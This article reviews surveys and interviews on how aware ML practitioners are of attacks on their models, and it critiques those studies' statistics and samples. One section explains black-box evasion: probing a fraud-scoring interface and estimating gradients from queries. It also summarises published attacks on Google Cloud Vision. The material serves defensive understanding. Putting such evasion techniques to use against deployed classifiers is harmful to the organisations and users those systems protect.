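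Up to half of the respondents had used general defenses such as access control, data cleaning and secure servers. Far fewer had used adversarial training or delays on repeated queries, and most did not know specialized privacy methods such as differential privacy. Some relied on their suppliers, as some of Microsoft's respondents had. One respondent hoped that the default security of Google's and Amazon's cloud services would be enough to protect both models and data.

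### How the awareness score works

The study's best-known result is that awareness was "relatively low". The researchers based this partly on a score calculated with factor analysis, a method used to look for a hidden quantity behind answers that tend to rise and fall together. Someone who knows about poisoning, for example, may also be more likely to know about evasion and data cleaning. The researchers interpreted the common factor in the 18 answers as awareness.

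They kept the 13 items that were most strongly related to this factor and dropped the other five. The factor accounted for 34% of the variation in the answers. Each respondent then received a factor score f, ranging from −1.55 to 2.21, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

awareness = (f + 1.55) / (2.21 + 1.55)

The respondent with the lowest score therefore gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1, however much either of them knows. Factor scores average zero by construction, so the average awareness is 1.55 / 3.76, or about 0.41. It would still be 0.41 if everybody knew far more but the scores were spread out in the same way. The median of 0.39 can't show that awareness was low in absolute terms. The 24% who knew none of the attacks are better evidence of low awareness.

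The choice of items is also a problem. The researchers dropped five items, including adversarial training, secure servers and monitoring of a model's inputs, but kept watermarking and homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data. A practitioner who monitors inputs and trains the model on adversarial examples therefore gets no credit for either.

The score is more useful for comparing respondents. Awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning (a correlation of 0.36), and people who developed their own applications or tools scored higher. The researchers found no significant relationship with academic degree or company size, though they could easily have missed one with company size because the 83 respondents were spread over nine size categories. Awareness was almost unrelated to how important respondents considered the security of their models (0.07). Fifty-four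 called it important or very important, perhaps partly because the introduction told them what the survey was about.

The sentence in the title came from one respondent, who went on to explain that the systems in question were for research rather than production. Someone whose model never leaves the laboratory may have little reason to think about securing it. The title has misled some readers, including Apruzzese and colleagues, who wrote that "many ML developers confessed" to never having thought about securing their models.

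### Unfamiliar categories and unnoticed risks

Developers may be aware of the risk even if they don't use researchers' categories. Mink and colleagues cite the 15 interviews as showing that machine learning professionals widely misunderstand the attacks, but 15 people at small firms are not enough to establish that, and some of the interviews are evidence against it.

One computer vision practitioner reported no training in security or adversarial machine learning, yet correctly explained that somebody could steal a model by sending in 100,000 images, collecting the results and building a model from them. Another participant, who had attended lectures on adversarial machine learning, thought that poisoning might apply to neural networks, although it works against many other kinds of model. The fraud cases also show that developers can be aware of an attack without knowing the technical terms,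 since the participant who reported them knew the danger from experience.

*Why do so?* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), the larger survey of 139 practitioners, contains a similar case. A respondent describes users who tried different comments to learn what would trigger a spam filter, then shared the results to help others get past it. The respondent mistakenly mentioned this under membership inference, when it is preparation for evasion, but had noticed the attackers and understood what they wanted.

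The inference is stronger when putting an attack in the wrong category leads to a wrong belief about who can carry it out. The participant who thought that poisoning required breaking into Google's cloud would probably overlook a customer who uploads bad data, which better passwords would not prevent. The participant who thought membership inference required a login could likewise overlook attackers who query a model that is open to the public.

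Reactions to the attack descriptions also suggest that some interviewees were unaware of the threat. Six of the 15 said they felt unsure about the subject once the interviewers raised it, and three of those six had not mentioned attacks on models before. The three's earlier silence probably did not reflect a considered judgment that the risk was small.

The questionnaire also supports this, since 24% of respondents recognized none of the attacks even with explanations in front of them. The wording may have inflated this figure a little, because its definition of evasion was a change so small that the input still looks normal to a person. That would exclude many of the crude tricks spammers and fraudsters use. But the questionnaire described impersonation broadly, as imitating a victim's data to gain unauthorized access, and these respondents did not recognize that either.

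Some practitioners who seem unaware of an attack know about it but think it unlikely. The computer vision practitioner who understood model stealing also knew that users could upload images and might try to get around the rules. This person did not consider poisoning a concern, judging the risk only by the attempts the company had noticed, which were few.

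## A survey of 139 practitioners on incidents and concern

By 2022, researchers had collected accounts of attacks on companies' machine learning systems but had no estimate of how many practitioners had encountered one. Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had, and presented the result as the first estimate of real incidents beyond those covered in the media. Their survey, published in a journal in 2023, also asked which attacks respondents considered relevant, why, and what their organizations did about security.

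### The questionnaire and the respondents

The anonymous online questionnaire had 32 questions about respondents' backgrounds, their organizations and the security of their AI systems. Eleven people tested it first. The researchers recruited from their own contacts, then joined Slack communities for machine learning practitioners and wrote to members directly, which brought in more people than general posts on social media. One community formed around the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models, and its members probably knew more about attacks than most practitioners. Respondents received no payment.

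Ten people explained why they declined to take part. Nine felt they knew too little, had never come across the topic or saw no relevance to their field, and one cited confidentiality. Refusals for lack of knowledge or interest inflate reported concern, and refusals over confidentiality can hide incidents.

The largest groups worked in healthcare (18 respondents) and IT security (15). About 69% of the organizations were in the United States or Europe, and 45 respondents worked at organizations with more than 500 employees. Four in five respondents had taken a course in machine learning, about a third in security, and 40 in adversarial machine learning. The paper calls this coursework "knowledge", although the question was only about courses.

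Some of the 139 respondents had no system that anyone could attack. The paper calls them industrial practitioners, but 35 were academics without industry experience. An overlapping group worked on early-stage projects, with 24 respondents starting to develop models and 32 getting models into production. Either 50 or 59 already had models in production, depending on which of two inconsistent figures in the paper is right.

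The researchers included a made-up attack to check whether respondents would rate any threat as relevant. It was described as a pattern in the training data that could delete the model after training. Some respondents rated it highly, but its average rating was 0.26, compared with 1.71 to 2.37 for the five real attacks, so most respondents did distinguish between the descriptions. Tiredness can't explain the low rating, because two real attacks came later in the survey and scored much higher.

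### From 24 circumventions to five attacks

The survey measured experience of incidents by asking about "circumvention" of AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said they had experienced at least one case, and the researchers asked each of them to describe the most severe. Seven reported a single case, and eight reported more than four.

| What the respondent described | Respondents | Share of all 139 |
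|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack | 3 | 2.2% |
| Poisoning attack | 2 | 1.4% |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 | 6.5% |
| Data breach | 6 | 4.3% |
| Other security incident | 4 | 2.9% |

So only five of the 24 described an attack on machine learning. The four incidents in the last row were two thefts of computing resources, an interception of traffic between two workflows, and botnet communication. One respondent's organization had been badly affected by crypto-miners, programs that use a victim's computers to produce digital currency. An attacker can do that to any powerful computer, whether or not it runs a model.

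Five of 139 respondents is 3.6%. If the respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 1.5% to 8%. The researchers' classification of the replies adds uncertainty, because several are doubtful.

| Replies counted as attacks on machine learning | Number | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two clearest cases | 2 | 1.4% | 0.4% to 5% |
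| Also a vague report of poisoning | 3 | 2.2% | 0.7% to 6% |
| Also two replies about autonomous vehicles (the published count) | 5 | 3.6% | 1.5% to 8% |
| Also all nine unclear replies | 14 | 10.1% | 6% to 16% |
| Also all six data breaches | 20 | 14.4% | 9.5% to 21% |

The two respondents who mentioned autonomous vehicles doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The respondent who gave the vague report said only that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs. Excluding these three replies leaves two cases. The researchers assumed that the data breaches had nothing to do with machine learning but said they couldn't be sure. Counting every breach and every blank reply would almost certainly give too high an estimate, though the survey results are consistent with it.

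In one of the two clear cases, job seekers flooded a recruitment system with applications to find out what worked. In the other, a partner company's employees who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and either delayed or sabotaged the work. Neither group had to break in, because the recruitment system was open to the public and the employees had access to the data through their job.

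The count may also miss attacks, since respondents described only their most severe case. Their answers add up to at least 70 circumventions, of which 15 can be classified. A respondent whose worst experience was a data breach might also have experienced an evasion attack but had no reason to mention it.

A few more incidents came up later in the questionnaire, when respondents explained why an attack seemed relevant. One had seen poisoning and evasion in a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break into a system. Another described "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a badly configured filter let one very common family of malware distort the training data, making the new model worse than the old one. The case of the users who experimented with comments to get past a spam filter is also one of these later incidents and is not counted among the five.

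The share of respondents who reported an attack also depends on who is counted. If none of the 35 academics reported an attack, the share among the other 104 respondents would be 4.8%. If all five attacks happened to people with models in production, the share in that group would be between 8% and 10%. The paper doesn't give the breakdown needed to confirm either figure.

Better incident records would settle some of these doubts. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a standard form for AI security incidents. It covers the stage of the system's life, the security measures in place, whether anyone got around them, and the effect on the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its sample answers distinguish an attacker who altered a file until it passed an AI security check from a user who did not know the system's limits. The vehicle replies lack this information.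 In *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Grosse and Biggio, who co-wrote the 2022 survey, worked with Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues on reports about compromised AI agents.

### Expectations and unprompted worries

Among respondents, 17.2% rated the risk of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as high or very high, and 49.6% rated it as low or very low. The share who rated it high or very high is almost equal to the 17.3% who had experienced a circumvention, but these are not necessarily the same people, and the question about experience had no time limit.

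The questionnaire opened with a question about the most pressing security challenges in the respondent's AI work, before it described any attack. Two of the researchers sorted the replies by topic, and a reply could fall under more than one.

| Topic | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Data (leaks, sensitive records, sharing) | 52 |
| Ordinary security, such as access control | 35 |
| Attacks on machine learning | 21 |
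| Organization, such as explaining risks to managers | 20 |
| Privacy and privacy law | 16 |
| Other machine learning problems, such as drift | 10 |

Poisoning came up seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once. The other mentions of attacks on machine learning were more general. One respondent said traditional attacks also apply to AI and still seem to be the most common. That fits the funnel, where data breaches and other security incidents outnumber attacks on machine learning by ten to five.

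The printed question mentions only "security challenges", so a respondent who wrote "access control" answered it correctly. The paper, however, says the researchers explicitly asked about adversarial machine learning, and finds it notable that people raised ordinary security instead. Given the printed wording, the 21 mentions show how many people thought of attacks on models without prompting, which is a stricter measure of concern than a rating given after reading a description.

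Replies about data are harder to interpret because about half of them were no more specific than "data leak" or "data security". An attacker can copy a customer database using a stolen password, or extract information about it through membership inference, and either would count as a leak.

### Why attacks seemed relevant or irrelevant

For each attack, respondents read a two-sentence description that didn't name it, rated it from "irrelevant" to "very relevant", and explained the rating in their own words. The explanations are probably the most useful part of the survey because they show whether a low rating came from a fact about the system, a judgment about attackers or a misunderstanding.

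| Reason for irrelevance | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference | Model stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders have no access to the data or model | 14 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| Doesn't apply to this use | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| No motivated attacker | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| People check the data | 5 | – | – | – |
| Another defense in place | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| Data not sensitive | – | – | 9 | – |
| Hard to carry out | 3 | 3 | – | 4 |
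| *Replies arguing for irrelevance* | *51* | *49* | *45* | *40* |

A dash means the paper reports no count. The two researchers counted a reason only when both had identified it in the reply, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher.

Many of the arguments against worrying about poisoning are sound. A respondent whose organization collected its training data in its own clinical studies thought interference very unlikely, and few outsiders could reach such data. But arguments based on access can overlook insiders. One respondent wrote that no one could access the training samples, yet somebody must collect and label them, and people hired to do that work carried out the sabotage in the funnel.

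The same argument is much weaker against evasion, which requires only an ordinary input. Eleven respondents nevertheless dismissed evasion because outsiders could not reach the data. One listed multifactor logins, role-based access, monitoring and encryption as protection.

The questionnaire may have caused part of this confusion. It described evasion as "altering test data to harm model performance during deployment". To a machine learning practitioner, test data usually means a stored set of examples for measuring accuracy before release. Someone who read it that way could reasonably reply that the set was secure. The questionnaire's next sentence mentioned specially crafted inputs, but five of the replies were about training data. The ratings for evasion may therefore be too low. The later survey of 271 practitioners asked about access separately.

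Doubts about motive are harder to assess. Eight respondents doubted that anyone would want to poison their data, and seven doubted that anyone would gain from evasion. These doubts may be reasonable for a podcast archive or an internal forecasting tool. But the sabotage case shows how a motive can be missed, because the labelers' only possible gain from the model's errors was keeping their jobs.

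Respondents who considered poisoning relevant most often explained that it applied to their own system (10 mentions). One who used AI for security wrote that tampering with the training data was one of the best ways to get around it. Other reasons concerned the model's performance (9 mentions), a credible attacker (5), wrong decisions (4), financial loss (3) and bias (3). Three people said they had already encountered a poisoning attack.

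For evasion, respondents mentioned worse performance most often, 11 times. Six respondents rated evasion as relevant but treated it as an accidental failure, such as overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Those six are worried about reliability, so their ratings overstate concern about attackers. Four respondents found evasion easy to carry out, and four found it hard to defend against.

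Respondents feared the other attacks for more commercial or legal reasons. For membership inference, 21 mentions concerned a data breach. One respondent feared that clients could learn about their competitors, and others cited European data protection law. For model stealing, eight mentions concerned intellectual property and five concerned a competitor's profit. Three respondents dismissed model stealing, saying they replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless.

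Poisoning received the highest average rating, 2.37, ahead of evasion at 1.99. The paper says this confirms Microsoft's finding that organizations fear poisoning most. Its appendix is more cautious, because every respondent rated poisoning before the other attacks and may have tired afterward. Poisoning also led among the worries respondents named before seeing any list, but seven mentions to three is a small difference.

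### What goes with concern, and what goes with defenses

The researchers also tested which characteristics of people and organizations were associated with experience, concern and defenses. They write that some factors "predict" others, but each participant answered all the questions at one time, so the results can't show which factors came first.

| Outcome | Linked to | No link found |
|---|---|---|
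| Experience: number of circumventions | Nothing tested | Field, organization size, years with models in production, job role, courses, education |
| Concern: rating of particular attacks | Course in adversarial machine learning; expected risk; work in IT security; course in machine learning | Past circumventions, job role |
| Defenses: number of measures | Past circumventions, expected risk, years with models in production | Organization size |

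The null result for experience is weak evidence that all organizations face the same risk. Only 24 people reported any circumvention, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. The 15 respondents in IT security reported an average of 1.0 circumvention each, compared with 0.44 for everyone else, but in such a small group the difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.27). The appendix lists the 1.0 average under healthcare. This must be a labeling error, because the table compares the group with 124 others, which is the number left after removing the 15 IT security respondents from the 139 surveyed.

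Past circumventions were linked to defenses but not to concern about any particular attack. This is plausible because most circumventions were not attacks on machine learning. Finding crypto-miners on its servers, for example, gives a firm a reason to write an incident plan but not to worry more about poisoning.

"Defenses" here means how many of seven measures were in place: documentation, guidelines, mitigations, fail-safe plans, human review, incident response and security testing. The average was about 2.9. A page of guidelines adds as much to the count as a full testing program, and a high total is weak evidence of resistance to any one attack. The direction of the link between defenses and experience of incidents is also uncertain. Organizations may add measures after an incident, but those with testing and incident response are more likely to notice one.

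The link between knowledge and concern is the survey's most consistent result. The 40 people who had taken a course in adversarial machine learning rated all five real attacks as more relevant than the other 99 did. Evasion, for example, averaged 2.65 in the first group and 1.73 in the second. The groups differed little on the made-up attack (0.52 and 0.15, p = 0.33), which suggests that people who had taken a course weren't simply rating every threat highly.

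Taking a course may make people aware of dangers they had overlooked. The researchers point out that people who are already worried may also be more likely to sign up for courses. People whose jobs involve real attackers may have reason both to worry and to take a course, and recruiting through a community built around an attack library could have added such people to the sample.

Another possible explanation is the scoring. Respondents could also answer "I don't know" or "I don't understand", and the researchers included replies without a rating in their averages. The made-up attack averaged 0.26, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.85. On a four-step scale without negative numbers, the standard deviation could be at most about 1 with an average that low. Some replies must therefore have counted as negative, probably the ones without a rating. If so, a respondent who did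 not understand evasion lowered the average more than one who understood it and called it irrelevant. Part of the gap between the groups may then reflect differences in understanding rather than concern.

This could also explain why the result seems to conflict with that of Boenisch and colleagues, who found that awareness was almost unrelated to how important people considered the security of their models. People can call security important without knowing about any attacks, but they need some idea of how a specific attack works to rate it.

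### Two groups with the wrong labels

The researchers divided respondents into 48 people with technical roles and 91 with non-technical roles to test whether closeness to the models mattered. These sizes don't fit the jobs in the sample. The paper reports that 23.7% were machine learning engineers, 20.9% machine learning researchers and 20.1% data scientists, which makes 33, 29 and 28 people, or 90 technical people in total. The others included nine domain experts, five auditors and three product owners, and most of the rest wrote in a role of their own, such as consultant or chief executive.

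The column labels in the appendix table are almost certainly swapped. The appendix's introduction places the technical group on the left, but the left column is headed "non-technical". With the labels corrected, the 91 technical people averaged 0.34 circumventions and the 48 others averaged 0.81. A reader who trusted the printed labels would think the technical group had reported more than twice as many incidents on average as the others. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.15), and the paper's conclusion that role made no difference stands.

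### Sixty tests on one sample

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if no real link exists. Researchers commonly call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so about one test in 20 will look significant by chance when no real link exists. The appendix contains about 60 tests, and the paper mentions others that it does not discuss. It describes no correction for running so many tests.

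Fifteen of the tests compare attacks with one another. Among the other 47, chance alone would produce two or three significant results, and the paper reports about 15. Some of these links are therefore probably real, but the survey can't show which ones. The usual strict correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.001. None of the links with courses, expected risk, IT security or the number of defenses meets it. The only result that does is that the 20 women rated backdoors as less relevant than the 99 men did. The researchers had expected women to be at least as concerned as men, and the paper does not discuss the finding.

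That correction is harsh when the tests overlap, as they do here. The link between the course and concern appears across several attacks, so it deserves more trust than an isolated result such as the link between the course and the number of defenses. For the latter, the paper gives two p-values, 0.0024 in the text and 0.05 in the appendix. The test statistic in the appendix matches 0.05, which makes the result borderline even without a correction.

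### Twelve professionals from Carnegie Mellon's survey

A second survey seems to support the link between security background and concern. Kakkad and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, posted it in February 2026 but had recruited at a conference in March 2023, so some of the answers may be almost as old as those in the larger survey. Twenty-four people replied to posters and a message board notice. The researchers selected 12 and paid them $5 each to complete a ten-minute online questionnaire.

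Even a perfect survey of 12 people could detect only very large differences. Seven of the 12 had some education in security and five had none. If all seven were concerned about attacks, the difference between the groups would be statistically significant only if at least three of the other five were unconcerned, a gap of 100% against 40% or less.

The paper nevertheless reports three significant links, with security work experience, security education and privacy education. All three results depend on a calculation error. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small samples. Its p-value is the sum of the probabilities of the observed table of answers and of every possible table that is no more likely. The paper uses only the probability of the observed table, which can be small even when the result is unsurprising. For example, a fair coin tossed 100 times lands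 heads exactly 50 times only 8% of the time, although that is the most likely result.

| Background | Published figure | Result of the published formula | Correct p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security work experience | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| Security education | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Machine learning work experience | 0.101 | 0.606 | 1.00 |
| Machine learning education | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.07 |
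| Privacy work experience | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.43 |
| Privacy education | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.73 |

None of the correct p-values is below 0.05, even before adjusting for the six tests. Security education and machine learning education both have a p-value of 0.07, so the results don't support the paper's claim that the first matters and the second doesn't.

The printed formula for machine learning work experience contains an extra factor of 3!, and removing it gives the published result of 0.101. The error in the two privacy results is more serious. The summary table and the text report a link with privacy education but none with privacy work experience, while the formulas in the appendix give 0.177 for education and 0.010 for work experience. The paper's own method therefore supports the opposite conclusion, a link with work experience and none with education, although the correct method detects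 neither link.

The direction of the security result is unclear too. Of the seven people with security education, six called security "moderately relevant" to machine learning and only one called it "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without security education. If anything, security education seems to go with moderate answers.

It is unclear which question these answers belong to. The paper cites a question on whether machine learning is essential in today's computing, which is unrelated to concern. The answer options in the appendix match a different question, on how relevant security is to machine learning, so the question number is probably a misprint. Even then, a respondent could consider security highly relevant to machine learning without seeing a threat to their own employer.

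Five of the 12 participants in this survey (42%, with an interval from about 19% to 68%) said they had encountered a security issue related to machine learning during a project. This figure is not comparable with the 17.3% in the larger survey, because a security issue can be a weakness that nobody has exploited. Some participants described weaknesses of this kind. One said that attackers could easily evade feature extraction, the step that turns raw data into the values a model uses.

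## Interviews on why defenses are not built (2023)

The studies above found few defenses against attacks on machine learning, but none looked closely at why practitioners do not build them. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers to find out. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defense. The researchers found obstacles at three stages: learning that the attacks exist, judging whether one's own system is at risk, and building a defense.

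### The participants and the interviews

The researchers advertised on Upwork, a freelance hiring website, and accepted people with at least a year's experience building predictive models for a company or preparing data for such models. They also included their trial interview, with a practitioner they already knew, in the final data. The participants lived in 14 countries and worked on subjects including house prices, faulty car parts, conference call transcripts and postal finances. Their average age was 27, and their median experience was three years.

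The interviewers first asked about participants' training and current projects, to see whether anyone would mention security unprompted. They then asked about security in general, and finally about attacks on models. They asked participants to explain adversarial machine learning before defining it for them. Some confused it with generative adversarial networks, which train two models against each other to produce realistic data and have nothing to do with attackers.

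### Why practitioners don't learn about attacks

Several participants said the field produces more new knowledge than anyone can absorb. They mostly learned what a project, employer or degree required, which rarely included attacks on models.

Participants doubted that the clients and managers who often set project requirements knew about the attacks. Only one participant, a defense contractor, recalled an assignment that took the attacks into account. Compliance training covered passwords, phishing and access to data. One engineer had earned security certificates to reassure large clients, but Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in protecting models that clients could have demanded.

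Three participants had come across adversarial machine learning at university, all in master's programs. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defense in concrete terms. Two had taken courses that consisted largely of reading research papers. No participant had come across the subject in an online course, although such courses were an important source of training, particularly for people without a technical degree.

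Research papers were therefore one of the main sources left, and participants found them hard to use. One data scientist had to read papers three or four times because they skipped the basics. Another complained that papers seldom explained whether a technique was feasible in practice. Blogs and podcasts reached more people but focused on how attackers break things and covered little about remedies.

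Participants relied on colleagues to recommend courses and explain difficult papers, but only the defense contractor worked with specialists in machine learning security. An engineer whose company held lunchtime talks to bring in ideas from other teams could not recall one about security.

Some participants had never looked for information because they thought security had nothing to do with models. They knew that training data could leak but assumed that protecting the stored data was enough, overlooking membership inference. One engineer called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields" and did not want to learn more. Others became curious once the interviewer explained the attacks, but interest shown in a paid interview is weak evidence that they later took a course.

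### Tests that measure accuracy

Only one participant had tested a model against attacks before release. The others who tested their models measured performance on ordinary data, which is almost no indication of how well a model withstands attacks.

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test examples for which F(x) = y, where F is the model, x the input and y the correct answer. Robust accuracy is the share for which F(x + δ) = y for every change δ up to a chosen size. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because δ can be zero, but it can be far lower. A model that gets 97 of 100 photographs right might get none right after an attacker slightly alters each one. Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure this vulnerability, and neither do precision, recall and the other standard scores that participants used, because developers calculate them all on unaltered data.

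A few teams did try to break their models by hand. A data scientist in the car industry invited colleagues to enter anything they liked and promised a treat to whoever made the model fail. Other teams tried negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences. Tests like these could expose the crude tricks that many real attackers use, so they are useful despite being informal. But the testers were looking for accidental errors and would be unlikely to find a small change that an attacker had calculated.

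None of the participants monitored a deployed model for attacks. Some compared recent data with the previous month's or waited for clients to complain, and others did not monitor their models at all. These checks could reveal an attack that made a model visibly worse, but only after it had done harm, and they would probably miss a single adversarial example. This is another reason to treat the surveys' incident figures with caution.

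### A public interface and an imagined break-in

The clearest misunderstanding came from the engineer whose company offered its models through a public interface. The engineer thought that to use adversarial examples, an attacker would first have to break deep into the company's back end, the internal computers behind the interface, and change data there. Since such a break-in was difficult and would cause bigger problems anyway, the engineer saw little reason for concern.

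An attacker can attempt evasion without access to the back end, because evasion changes the input that the attacker sends, and the public interface accepts inputs from outside. An intruder in the back end could also do great damage, for example by poisoning the training data.

Suppose such an interface scores payments for fraud and blocks any score above 0.50. An attacker submits a payment and gets 0.62. A slightly smaller amount lowers the score to 0.60, while a later time of day raises it to 0.63. The attacker now knows to lower the amount and leave the time alone, and can repeat this until the payment passes.

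For an image with thousands of pixels, changing one value at a time would take too many queries. The attacker can instead add a small random pattern u to the whole image x, then subtract it, and compare the two scores s:

slope in direction u ≈ [s(x + σu) − s(x − σu)] / 2σ

Here σ is a small number that sets the size of the change. Multiplying each slope by its pattern and averaging over many patterns gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. A white-box attacker would calculate the gradient from the model's parameters. A black-box attacker has to send queries to estimate it, but doesn't need access to the back end.

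Researchers had done this to a commercial service five years before the interviews appeared. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision, which returns a list of labels for any picture a user sends. The researchers had no knowledge of the model and no list of every possible label. They started from a photograph of a dog and altered it until a person would see a group of skiers, while the service still labeled it "dog".

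Later attacks needed very few queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 of the researchers' own models to find image changes that were likely to fool the same Google service. The attack changed the top label on 91 of 100 test images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is easier than forcing a particular one. Still, limiting the number of queries would hardly slow down such an attack.

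Both attacks involved photographs, and the engineer did not disclose what the company's models did. Financial or customer records can be harder to manipulate, because an altered income or address has to remain believable. Mink and colleagues call the system vulnerable but did not test it. The engineer's belief about the access an attacker needs is wrong for any model that outsiders can query, but the interview doesn't show whether an attack would have succeeded or been worth the effort. The slides for Mink and colleagues' conference talk attribute the remark to another participant, a sales forecaster.

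### Separate teams and nobody in charge

Participants who understood the danger still faced obstacles inside their companies. Defending against a backdoor, for example, may require several teams to cooperate. The attacker plants the backdoor in the data, and the company has to catch it during data collection or training, but the damage appears only once the model is in use.

At many of the participants' companies, the people responsible for these steps hardly spoke to each other. A data scientist who built models to summarize contracts trained them on whatever the client delivered and did not know whether the data engineers had checked it. An engineer who collected data knew little about the models others would build with it. A manager in banking had never worked on a project with the security team and described the two groups as living in different worlds.

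Nobody had clearly assigned responsibility for attacks on models either, and participants gave different answers about who should deal with security problems.

| Participant's work | Who the participant held responsible |
|---|---|
| Predicting house prices | Web developers |
| Predicting logistics | The security programmer |
| Forecasting government finances | Security or IT staff |
| Classifying survey respondents | The owner of the company |

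The people in the right-hand column may have assumed that the data scientists were taking care of it. Only one participant said their company had a dedicated team for such attacks.

Time and money were also short. The logistics engineer's projects had such tight schedules that nobody had time to develop defenses. The defense contractor estimated that adequate protection would require three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year. That may be realistic for a military supplier, but a small firm could start with much less, such as a log of queries.

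Participants disagreed about whether to give up accuracy for security. The government forecaster refused to give up any, while the logistics engineer thought customers would accept a loss if the project would otherwise collapse. Kakkad and colleagues also found concern about accuracy among their 12 professionals, about two thirds of whom expected security practices to affect accuracy more than speed or general performance. This concern applies only to defenses that change the model.

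Many participants would have looked for a ready-made defense in a Python package or in Google's cloud service, but none knew of one. Mink and colleagues point to four free toolkits that already existed, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Part of the problem, then, was that the people who wanted these tools had not heard of them. Practitioners also wanted defenses built into the libraries they used every day, and a separate research toolkit does not meet that need.

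### What the 21 interviews can establish

Mink and colleagues set out to find obstacles rather than count them, so they mostly write that "several" or "a few" participants faced one. They chose participants for variety rather than to represent the profession. The interviewers also asked participants different follow-up questions, so someone who did not mention a lack of time may not have been asked about it.

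An obstacle that affects 20% of practitioners would be absent from a random sample of 21 only about 1% of the time (0.80^21), and one that affects 5% would be absent about a third of the time (0.95^21). The list therefore probably includes the common obstacles but may lack some rarer ones.

The two main counts, "nearly half" and "all but one", are poor estimates for the whole profession. Even if the sample were random, one defender among 21 would be compatible with a true share as high as about 24%.

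Recruiting on Upwork adds a bias of unknown size. Only three participants described themselves as freelancers or self-employed, and 12 had full-time jobs, so the sample is less unusual than one might expect from a freelancing site. But it probably leaves out senior staff at large technology companies, who have less reason to look for extra work online. Those companies are also the most likely to have specialists in attacks on models. People hired for short projects may see only a small part of a company, which would make its teams look more isolated than they are.

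The study also lacks the security department's view, because Mink and colleagues interviewed only people on the machine learning side. Microsoft's researchers had interviewed both developers and security staff at each organization. If the teams don't talk to each other, a data scientist may not know about defenses the security team might have put in place, such as limiting queries or checking incoming data.

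The count of defenses also depends on how "defense" is defined. The participant who classified survey respondents had removed private information from the data without being told to. Mink and colleagues later list removing sensitive training data as a simple remedy, so by that standard the participant had taken a defensive measure.

### The assumption that defenses should be there

The word "barrier" implies that people should build defenses and would do so if nothing stopped them. But some participants arguably had little to defend against. One participant, for example, used the company's internal data to make financial forecasts and detect faulty car parts. It is not obvious who would attack such a model or how they would reach it.

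The researchers respond first with evidence that attacks happen. Attackers have poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, so that it flagged harmless ones. Others fooled facial recognition at the Chinese financial company Ant Group to impersonate customers. Mink and colleagues add that researchers have repeatedly broken commercial systems, and that there may be more attacks than the known cases because attacks are hard to detect. This evidence shows that some firms need protection, but not that a company with only an internal forecasting model does, since strangers could reach the systems at VirusTotal and Ant Group and had a reason to attack them.

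The researchers recommend that companies be able to monitor the risk and respond if necessary. They do not prescribe particular defenses, partly because nobody knows which of today's defenses will withstand new attacks. A company could follow this advice and conclude that its models need no changes.

The misunderstandings are the better reply to the objection. Leaving a system undefended can be a rational choice, but the engineer with the public interface had not made that choice, because he or she had judged the risk using a false belief about what an attacker needs. More generally, a company that has never considered the attacks cannot have decided that they are unimportant.

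### What the researchers recommended

Mink and colleagues first propose making specific people responsible for machine learning security. They recommend informal "champions" who promote security within machine learning teams and, where a company can afford it, a specialist in model security. A smaller firm could train one member of its security team in machine learning. They also support the proposal in Microsoft's study to build security checks into each stage of development, because teams are less likely to skip scheduled checks to meet deadlines.

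They want required undergraduate courses to cover attacks together with practical defenses, because the many practitioners who stop at a bachelor's degree would miss the subject if it were taught only in advanced seminars. They also suggest that popular articles about attacks link to tools readers can use.

They recommend starting with lightweight monitoring, which shows a company whether it has a problem without reducing accuracy. Logging queries can create a privacy risk, so the company has to decide what to keep and who may read it. Developers should make defenses cheap, easy to use and, ideally, part of popular libraries.

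These proposals fit the obstacles described in the interviews, but the study did not test them. The evidence for champions comes from ordinary software teams, where many developers already knew about common vulnerabilities. A champion in a machine learning team might first have to persuade colleagues that adversarial attacks exist.

### Training since 2023

Some of the missing training now exists. In February 2026, CompTIA launched *SecAI+*, a professional certificate. Its section on securing AI systems, which makes up 40% of the exam, covers attacks on models and data pipelines. Clients can now demand the kind of certificate that Mink and colleagues could not find. But CompTIA recommends that candidates have at least two years of hands-on cybersecurity experience, which few data scientists have.

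The researchers also knew of no course on Coursera, a large online learning platform, that covered the subject. Macquarie University now offers one on Coursera, with material on adversarial inputs, poisoning and defenses. UCR Extension, the continuing education school of the University of California, Riverside, ran an online course in the first half of 2026 for about $950. Macquarie's course is part of a cybersecurity program, and UCR's description starts with uses of machine learning in cybersecurity. A data scientist who considers security a separate field is unlikely to come across either course by chance.

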